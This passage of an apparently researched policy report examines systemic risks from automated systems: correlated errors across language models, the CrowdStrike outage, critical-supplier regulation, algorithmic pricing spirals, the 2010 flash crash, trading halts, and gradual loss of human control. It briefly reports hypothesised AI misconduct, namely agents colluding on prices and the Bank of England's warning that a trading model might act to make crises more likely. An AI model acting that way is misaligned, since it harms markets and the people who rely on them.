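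These are good arguments about hiring, but they don't apply well to catastrophes. The number of loans isn't fixed, so when every bank's software wrongly rejects the same shopkeepers, the money doesn't necessarily go to anyone else. The number of blackouts isn't fixed either, so a failure at one power station doesn't prevent a failure at another. Averaging reduces errors of judgment, but it puts every user on the same software, which can crash for all of them at once.

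### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Avoiding the market leader protects an organisation only if its alternative fails at different times. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measured how often every system failed the same person. Systems that shared training data did so more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether language models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the second leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, they did so 60% of the time, compared with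 a third for random guessing. On the first, where most questions had more answers to choose from, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated any link between the models. A bank that bought both would have gained almost no diversity from using two suppliers.

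Such figures are difficult to interpret. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement a researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Suppose two models answer every easy question correctly and get half of the hard ones right, independently of each other. If half the questions are easy, each model is right 75% of the time. A researcher who knew only their accuracy would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 62.5% of the questions. They would actually match on 75%, with no connection between them. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking only at shared wrong answers, but they acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

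The same objection applies more strongly to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. But errors can correlate simply because all forecasters face the same outcomes. Two people who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers were probably also in the models' training data.

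Models can fail together because of their training or because the question is hard. The immediate effect on public safety is about the same, but the remedy differs. New suppliers can help when the cause is shared data, whereas when the question is hard, a regulator would do better to make sure that organisations can cope with a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with 20 models scoring real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20%. Part of that gap may be due to applicants who were unsuitable for the job rather than to errors by the models. None of these experiments covered systems that run payments or power stations, and the models tested are now old, so the results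 can't be used to estimate directly how often such systems would fail together.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest recent case of a shared dependency involved CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software watches computers for signs of attack and blocks suspicious activity without human approval. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a small file that described new kinds of suspicious behaviour. The file made the program look for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch, and the company sent the file to all its customers at once. Even customers who had chosen to stay one version behind received it, because that setting didn't apply to files of this kind.

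Microsoft estimated that the fault crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Systems failed the same morning at airlines, hospitals, banks and some American emergency call centres. Parametrix, which insures against technology outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. California's SB 53 would not have applied, because no frontier model was involved. Even if one had been, the losses might not all count as property damage under the law, since they were mostly lost business and repair costs.

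CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start were unable to download the correction, so technicians often had to delete the file by hand, one machine at a time. About 97% of the affected computers were running again after six days, and 99% after ten. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while other large US airlines that used the same software recovered sooner.

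Several things kept the outage from being worse. Apple and Linux computers didn't crash, and neither did Windows computers that ran another company's security software or were switched off during the 78 minutes. The fault was also obvious, so nobody went on relying on a broken system, and it left most data intact. Deleting one file was enough to fix a computer. A fault that changed medical doses or bank balances without anyone noticing could have lasted for weeks, and the victims might have had no reliable records to use to correct the errors.

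Releasing the file in stages would have been a simple precaution. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages and lets customers delay them. Staged release works against faults that show up quickly, but a model that misjudges borrowers only in a recession would pass through every stage undetected.

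### Supervision of critical suppliers

Financial regulators traditionally supervised banks and left the banks to manage their own suppliers. That works poorly when thousands of banks depend on one supplier, because no single bank can see the whole dependency or has the bargaining power to inspect the supplier. The European Union and the United Kingdom have therefore given regulators direct powers over some suppliers that apply before any harm occurs.

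The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), European authorities used those registers to find the most important suppliers and designated 19 as critical in November 2025. The criteria included how hard a supplier would be to replace and how far firms had concentrated their business with it, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The list includes Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

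One of the three European financial authorities oversees each supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate. The fine can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. The authority's recommendations for reducing risk are not binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service. That threat is hard to carry out against the most important suppliers, because a bank can't leave its cloud provider in a week.

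The British regime can impose binding rules on suppliers. It took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to nobody until the Treasury made its first designations. These covered subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle from 13 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. A second group in November brought the total to nine, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents. Regulators oversee only the services that are critical to finance, and banks remain responsible for their own arrangements. Neither the British nor the European regime has yet led to a publicly known fine, so there is little evidence of how they work under pressure.

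CrowdStrike is on neither list, which shows how hard it is to pick critical suppliers in advance. Neither list includes a company whose main business is developing AI models. A British parliamentary committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

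Both regimes also concentrate on keeping services running. BlackRock, for example, has been designated, and its Aladdin platform helps many investment firms measure their risks. Regulators can check that Aladdin will survive a power cut or a cyberattack, but if it underestimated the same risk for every customer, an ordinary resilience test wouldn't reveal the error. The European registers have a similar gap because they record contracts, which don't show whether two suppliers' models make the same mistakes.

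### What diversity and fallback systems cost

A legislature could instead require organisations to use different systems. Kolt's principle of diversification is about regulatory methods, but the same reasoning applies to software. The table extends the earlier example to two suppliers, each serving 500 organisations:

| Arrangement | Average failures a month | Chance that all 1,000 fail together within ten years |
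|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent systems, each with a 1% monthly chance of failure | 10 | Practically zero |
| One shared system, 0.5% | 5 | 45% |
| Two independent systems, 0.5% each | 5 | 0.3% |
| Two systems, 0.5% each, with a tenth of failures from a shared cause | 5 | 6% |

The second supplier removes most of the risk of total failure, but the benefit depends heavily on how independent the two systems are. Having two suppliers also makes partial failures more common. The chance that at least 500 organisations fail together at least once in ten years rises from 45% to about 70%. Using two suppliers is therefore worthwhile only if the failure of all the organisations is much more than twice as bad as the failure of half of them.

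Independent failure is hard to achieve even when programmers try. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two American universities write the same missile-defence program separately. They ran each version on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, much as Kim's models did.

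Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms hired the best people when each used one of the latest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random mixture did. A rule that forced some firms to use older or weaker models would have made hiring worse. But earlier research discussed in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. For those tasks, a regulator could ask for variety without accepting more errors.

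Using several systems also costs more money. Hedden and Raghavan note that collecting data, cleaning it and building models is expensive, and each additional system repeats some of that work. Form3, one of the British payment firms now under supervision, runs its service on several cloud providers at once so that payments continue when one of them fails. It has to build and test its software for all of them. DORA requires financial firms to assess the risk of relying on one supplier and prepare a way to leave it, but using several suppliers is optional.

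Under U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy since 1993, designers of digital safety systems must assume that one software fault disables every copy of the system. If the plant couldn't then shut down safely, they must add a different way to shut it down. The same fault must be unlikely to disable this fallback, but the fallback can be much simpler than the main system, and the policy doesn't require two suppliers for everything. A bank could keep an old scoring formula for emergencies, and a hospital could keep paper forms and staff who know how to use them. Requiring a fallback is most useful where an interruption would kill people or stop payments, while the cost would be hard to justify for software that recommends films.

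### Competition law

Competition authorities can increase the number of suppliers, but they rarely act to improve resilience. In both Europe and the United States, a company may lawfully win most of a market by selling a better product. The authorities can act when a company abuses its position to exclude rivals, or when a merger would substantially reduce competition. A scoring company that grew because its scores were accurate would not have broken any rule, even if every bank in the country depended on it.

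Competition law has dealt with shared algorithms in one setting, pricing. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and alleged that competing landlords had used it to share private information and keep rents high. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to limit its use of landlords' private data. But if the software had used only public data and made the same mistake in the rents it recommended to every landlord, tenants and landlords might both have been harmed without any breach of competition law.

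Rules that make it easier to change supplier are more directly useful. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. This makes a fallback cheaper but doesn't ensure that it is independent, since ten competing lenders or software companies may all rent the same underlying model.

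The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. A regulator could enforce such a ban before any failure occurred, using only evidence of market share. But market share is a poor measure of the danger. Two algorithms could each hold half the lending market, which might satisfy the ban, and still reject the same people. Some employers and lenders would also have to give up the more accurate algorithm to comply.

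## Chain reactions between automated systems, and automatic halts

A chain reaction is a failure that grows because automated systems respond to one another's outputs. It can happen even when none of the systems is faulty and they come from different suppliers, so using a variety of systems, which protects against correlated failure, may not prevent it. Chain reactions are most dangerous when the systems respond faster than people can intervene and have no limits, such as a maximum price or number of orders.

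### Two pricing programs

In April 2011, a colleague of the biologist Michael Eisen tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies cost $35.54 on Amazon, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, according to Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011). Eisen watched the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, and worked out their pricing rules, which Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered one.

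Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they rose by 27% a day:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 3 | $3.53 million | $4.49 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and cut its price, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Bordeebook's program was still running and lowered its price in response.

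Each rule made sense alone, but together they caused the spiral because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. Neither seller could work out that product from its own program. If bordeebook had multiplied by 1.001 instead, both prices would have drifted slowly down. A ceiling of $1,000 in either program would also have prevented the spiral.

One round a day is slow enough for a person to intervene, but apparently neither seller was looking. Chiodo and Müller (2025) calculate in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* that at ten rounds a second, a $20 book would pass $2 million within five seconds.

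### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gave the official account of the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary.

Share prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in twenty minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using manual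 trading and programs that considered price and time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and never hold much, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began to sell them aggressively. Trading volume rose, so the fund company's program sold faster. Soon the high-frequency traders were largely passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund company's program counted all this trading as volume, although few outside buyers were left.

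A simplified calculation shows how such a program can speed itself up. Suppose other traders resell the contracts it sells, so that each sale leads to *m* contracts of trading in total. If *V* contracts trade in one minute, the program's selling then adds 0.09 × *m* × *V* to the next minute's volume. If *m* is 5, the multiplier (0.09 × *m*) is 0.45, and volume settles at about 1.8 times its normal level. If *m* is above about 11, the multiplier exceeds 1, and volume grows without limit, as the price of the fly book did.

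At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard operates when a trade would set off a series of automatic sales that would move the price beyond a set range, six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. It then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to recover, although the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

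Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price movement so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders could then be filled only at "stub quotes", token offers that nobody expects to be used, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

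### Competing explanations of the crash

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. It found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Together with slower traders who play a similar role, they never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company was selling. On this evidence, the fast programs didn't malfunction, and a regulator who had tested each of them alone might have found nothing wrong. The study isn't fully independent of the official account, which drew on an early version of it, and its authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

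In *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets and offer what they describe as suggestive evidence that these links broke down. Some firms make money by buying in one market and immediately selling at a higher price in another, which connects a seller in one market with buyers in others. When those firms withdraw, a large seller "only meets local buyers" (Menkveld 2017). According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash.

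American authorities later also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader in London, whom British police arrested in April 2015. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The CFTC claimed that he had "directly contributed" to the crash, as Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reported. He pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but that didn't settle whether he caused the crash. Academics who reconstructed the trading think it highly unlikely that he did, and he had used similar tactics on many days when no crash followed.

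The right legal response depends on what caused the crash. If a careless selling program caused it, regulators should require firms to limit their programs. If Sarao caused it, regulators need to enforce the ban on manipulation, and if the links between exchanges failed, they need to reconsider how markets connect. But an exchange can halt trading without knowing the cause, since it only needs to detect a sudden price movement.

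It is less certain how much the five-second pause contributed to the recovery. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that the pause led to the recovery, but it has an interest in saying so. A presentation by the SEC and CFTC (2010) also dates the rebound from the pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, as does the rise in prices while the largest seller was still selling, but nobody can rule out that buyers were about to return anyway.

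### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, and on the server without the new code, the setting still activated that function. The old function no longer counted completed trades, so the server kept sending orders that had already been filled. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

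Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old function too. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the loss. It nearly went bankrupt, and a competitor bought it.

Chiodo and Müller treat Knight as a case of algorithms within one firm interacting badly. It was hardly a chain reaction between firms, since the loss could grow without any response from other traders' programs. But it shows how losses can grow when a fast system has no limit.

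An SEC rule had already required brokers to have such limits since July 2011. They had to check orders automatically before sending them and block any that would exceed the firm's financial limits or were clearly mistaken. The SEC found that Knight's checks were inadequate and fined it $12 million, the first penalty under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful. An inspection before August 2012 might have helped much more.

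### Algorithmic collisions and multi-agent risk

Chiodo, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Müller, of the University of Cologne, use the term "algorithmic collision" for harmful interactions between algorithms whose owners may not know of each other. They call their work an early concept paper, and it contains examples and proposals but no experiments. In one example, a dinner host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty, while the guest thought it rude to leave food. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until Chiodo or Müller explained the problem. Self-driving cars from two companies can crash in a similar way if each car has a sensible method of avoiding a collision but the two methods steer the cars into each other.

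They propose that the law require systems to shut off automatically when they suddenly become much faster or larger than usual. They suggest that Knight could have survived with a limit of $1 million of trades a minute. That limit is too low to be practical, because the SEC estimated that the affected part of Knight's system handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares, which was roughly $5 million a minute on a normal day. A workable limit would have been higher, and Knight would have lost more money before reaching it.

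Chiodo and Müller also argue that putting safeguards on only some systems could deal with many collisions. Twenty systems can form 190 pairs, but the ten without safeguards can form only 45, so safeguards on half of all systems would deal with about three-quarters of the possible collisions. This estimate includes pairs that never interact, and it holds only if a safeguard on either system makes a collision harmless. The booksellers' spiral ended as soon as one of them intervened, but during the flash crash, firms' own shut-offs removed buyers and made individual share prices fall further. Automatic shut-offs can therefore cause a chain reaction if many systems use similar triggers and other systems depend on them.

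*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller classification, which distinguishes failures by the systems' goals and by whether people want the systems to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as the two cars do. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example on prices. The paper also describes seven risk factors that can produce these failures. One of them, "destabilising dynamics", covers the flash crash.

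Their discussion of that factor shows why testing one system at a time isn't enough. Q-learning, a standard method by which software learns from rewards, reliably finds the best strategy under modest conditions when only one agent uses it, but when several agents with partly conflicting aims use it, their strategies can cycle forever. Adding a new agent can also abruptly change how the whole group behaves, so a successful test with ten agents may reveal little about how eleven would behave. But most of this research uses small, abstract games, and Hammond and colleagues know of no case in which today's most advanced models have behaved chaotically in the mathematical sense.

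They suggest enforced pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour passes a threshold, limits on how many agents may interact, and control over the timing of updates. Some of these remedies resemble existing financial rules.

Central banks have begun to ask whether AI will make those rules inadequate. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead trading firms to take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board, a body of financial authorities from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. There is little evidence yet that AI has made market crashes more likely, but few regulators could easily detect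 such a change.

### Rules that restrain automated trading

Securities law has restrained automated decisions at speed for longer than almost any other field. Its main tools differ in when they operate and whom they affect:

| Tool | What triggers it | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade control | An order that is too large or clearly mistaken | One firm |
| Price band | A share price too far from its recent average | Everyone trading that share |
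| Market-wide halt | A large fall in a share index | Everyone in the market |
| Off-switch | A firm or exchange decides to use it | One firm |

Pre-trade controls are the only ones that act before the program has affected anyone else, but they can fail when staff can override them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a list of warnings about the rest, and the bank's program sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. The sales briefly pushed down prices across Europe. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million two years later.

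The American rules on price bands and market-wide halts date from the years after the flash crash. The market-wide rule in force in 2010 required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. On the day of the crash, the index fell at most 9.16% below the previous close, and a 10% fall so late in the afternoon would not have halted trading anyway. Regulators first tried pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes when the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this pause with bands around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% for large companies. Exchanges can't complete trades outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The new market-wide rule halts all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall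 of 20% ends trading for the day.

The European Union has required off-switches since 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its programs and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders. The CFTC proposed similar switches for American futures traders in 2015 but dropped the plan in 2020 in favour of general principles.

### How the halts have performed

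The new American bands faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell by more than 1,000 points soon after the market opened. The bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers work out a fund's value from the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not opened or were halted, so dealers couldn't value the funds and stopped bidding. Some funds fell by a third or more while their holdings fell much less. The bands prevented trades at a penny, but they also spread uncertainty from one security to another.

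A halt that covers only part of a connected market may move the selling elsewhere. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its shares while other exchanges continued. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by CFTC and SEC staff, reported that some people thought this had driven orders to places with fewer buyers and worsened the falls, while others thought it had attracted buyers and helped.

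China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016, a new rule took effect that halted share trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index fell 5% that afternoon, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Three days later it fell past both limits before 10 a.m., after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

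The likely reason is what economists call the magnet effect. As prices approach a level at which trading will stop, people who might want to sell later sell now, while they still can, which pushes prices towards that level. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing show in a mathematical model how the expectation of a halt can lower prices and make the halt more likely. China's design made this danger severe because the two levels were close together, and anyone who failed to sell between them could not sell until the next day. Individuals did most of the trading in China, so the rush to sell did not depend on fast programs.

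Market-wide halts stopped American trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time, the S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index never fell by the 13% that would have triggered a second halt the same day. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later found that the halts had worked as intended, with no significant magnet effect. The group's members helped to run the system they were judging, but the contrast with China is plausible, because American traders knew that the market would reopen and that the next halt was six percentage points away. The halts didn't reverse the fall in prices, and they shouldn't have, since the pandemic had made many companies less valuable.

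The record suggests that halts work best against falls that have no good reason, such as the E-mini's. They don't protect against slow falls. An index that fell 6% a day for five days would lose 27% of its value without triggering the American rule.

### Halts outside finance

Trading halts depend on features that other fields may lack. Most share trades pass through a few exchanges, which can stop them, and one national regulator can make those exchanges follow the same rule. Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades afterwards. However, during the flash crash, firms hesitated to buy partly because they feared that an exchange would cancel one half of a deal and leave them with the other. Halting trading is also fairly safe, because investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share.

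Electricity networks have a central operator and strong regulators, but nobody can pause them without causing a blackout, because supply must match demand from second to second. Operators instead disconnect some customers automatically to keep the rest supplied. Power stations also disconnect automatically to avoid damage, which can make the problem worse, as the trading firms' pauses did in 2010. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain caused generators to disconnect one after another. Each loss made the voltage harder to control, and within seconds Spain and Portugal had lost power.

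The law has done better at preventing devices on the grid from all acting at once than at stopping them once they do. Chiodo and Müller imagine that every electricity company independently identifies 2 a.m. as the cheapest time and switches on its customers' devices at that moment. A million car chargers of 7 kilowatts each would add 7 gigawatts of demand, the output of several large power stations. Since 2022, British regulations have required new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before responding to a signal to switch on. Demand would then rise by about 12 megawatts a second, which would give the grid operator time to respond. In 2012, Germany ordered changes to about 300,000 solar installations that would otherwise all have disconnected at the same grid frequency. These rules apply to manufacturers and network companies before any harm occurs,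 and an inspector can check compliance by testing a device.

Logistics has no central exchange. A shop's software orders from a wholesaler, whose software orders from a factory, often in different countries. If sales rise slightly and each of four firms in a chain orders 20% more than its customers do, to be safe, the last firm orders more than twice what shoppers are buying. No regulator can stop every firm's orders, and a ship can't easily return its cargo. But these reactions usually take days or weeks, so sharing sales data would help more than a halt would, because managers who can see what the final customers are buying have time to correct their orders.

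AI agents on the open internet are the hardest case. They can act on thousands of websites in many countries, and no single authority supervises them. Some of their actions, such as leaking a medical record, can't be reversed the way a bank can reverse a card payment. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, and anyone trying to stop one agent without stopping others would need some system of this kind.

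Parts of the internet are easier to control. Amazon, which runs the marketplace the two booksellers used, could have rejected any new price more than ten times the price of a used copy. Payment networks can limit how much an agent spends in a minute. The companies that supply the most widely used models could cut off an agent that runs on their computers. Such a halt would be easier to organise because the market is concentrated, though that concentration also makes correlated failure more likely. But if a supplier couldn't identify the agents responsible and had to switch off the whole model, it would also cut off every hospital, bank and government office that depended on it. Agents that run on privately held copies of a model would continue.

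## Gradual loss of human control, and the right to human review

Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think that organisations could cause a catastrophe by handing their decisions to software one at a time over many years. Each handover may look like good management, and there is no sudden event like a market crash, which an exchange can detect and respond to by halting trading. Europe's main legal safeguard is human review, in which a person examines an algorithmic decision and has the authority to change it.

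### The argument from cumulative harm

The argument has four premises:

1. Each delegation is reasonable by itself, because the software is cheaper, faster or more accurate than the people it replaces.
2. As an organisation relies on the software, it loses what it would need to manage without it: skilled staff, alternative systems and the authority to overrule the output.
3. No single delegation does enough damage, or breaks a clear enough rule, to trigger a legal duty.
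4. By the time the combined effect is plain, reversing it is very expensive or impossible.

If all four are true, a society could lose control of important decisions without anyone having chosen that result.

Suppose a benefits office has 200 caseworkers. Each year, software takes over the work of 20 of them, who retire and are not replaced. After one year, the office could reverse course by hiring 20 people and having the 180 remaining caseworkers train them. After ten years, it would have to hire 200 people, with nobody left to train them, while claims kept arriving. Each step saves the same amount per year but makes reversal more expensive, and the office's annual budget shows only the saving.

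The "single incident" wording of American statutes is one reason the third premise is plausible. Another is that responsibility is diluted when many people use the same algorithm. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, point out that designers can consider only the general case, while users know the particular one. Each may assume that the other will deal with a problem.

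### What people might lose

Scholars disagree about what the loss of control would consist of. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher focuses on legitimacy. An "algocracy" is a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, so it threatens legitimacy even when the decisions are good.

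Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know the purpose of the system, but they can't find a book without the algorithm's directions. Danaher doesn't think governments should simply resist such systems, since they can catch tax evaders and may be less biased than officials. He thinks the public gets better decisions but understands them less. People who can't follow a system also find it harder to notice when it starts to fail, though their loss of understanding isn't itself a catastrophe by any of the usual thresholds.

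Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and markets serve people for two reasons: people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its people. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, every state could come to resemble them.

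In this account, competition drives the process. A company that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals. The effects also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence the laws that might restrain it. People might stay rich but lose influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford food and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction could result and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

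This conclusion depends on AI that can replace people in almost every role, whereas the example of the benefits office does not. The process also still has far to go, since labour's share of American national income, by the paper's own figure, has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A lasting fall would be evidence for the paper's account, though it could have other causes.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) focuses more on resilience. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption leave people distrustful and institutions weak. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents.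 Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't cooperate well enough to restore order.

That cyberattack might count as a single incident under an American statute, but a law aimed only at the attack would not address what made it so destructive. Kasirzadeh therefore wants a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. She anticipates the objection that her model is too complex to use and replies that the complexity is real, so monitoring has to deal with it. But she doesn't say which signals would show that a society was near a critical threshold, and without them a regulator would have little to act on.

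### Whether people can take decisions back

Kasirzadeh compares the process to a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Real frogs jump out, and Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that societies do something similar. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes problems worse but ignore feedback that corrects them. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, resist and change the law. A forecast that extends current trends and assumes nobody will object is therefore unlikely to come true as written.

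Both governments and companies have made such reversals. In August 2020, after school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. It lowered almost 40% of them. Students protested, and the government dropped the algorithm after four days. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later the company was recruiting people again, and its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered.

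Klarna's case also suggests that companies don't always lose out to competitors by keeping human oversight. If customers prefer to deal with a person, or if unsupervised software makes expensive mistakes, the company that keeps its staff may win. But this advantage depends on customers noticing the difference and being able to go elsewhere. Welfare claimants and taxpayers can't switch to another agency when theirs makes mistakes.

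The exam grades were also unusually easy to reverse. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning, and each could compare the new grade with the teacher's prediction. Those predictions were also available to replace the algorithm's grades. If schools had relied on the algorithm for fifteen years, teachers might have stopped making predictions. Jedlička's objection is strong against the idea that loss of control is inevitable, but weaker against the fourth premise, which concerns how hard a reversal is once people demand it.

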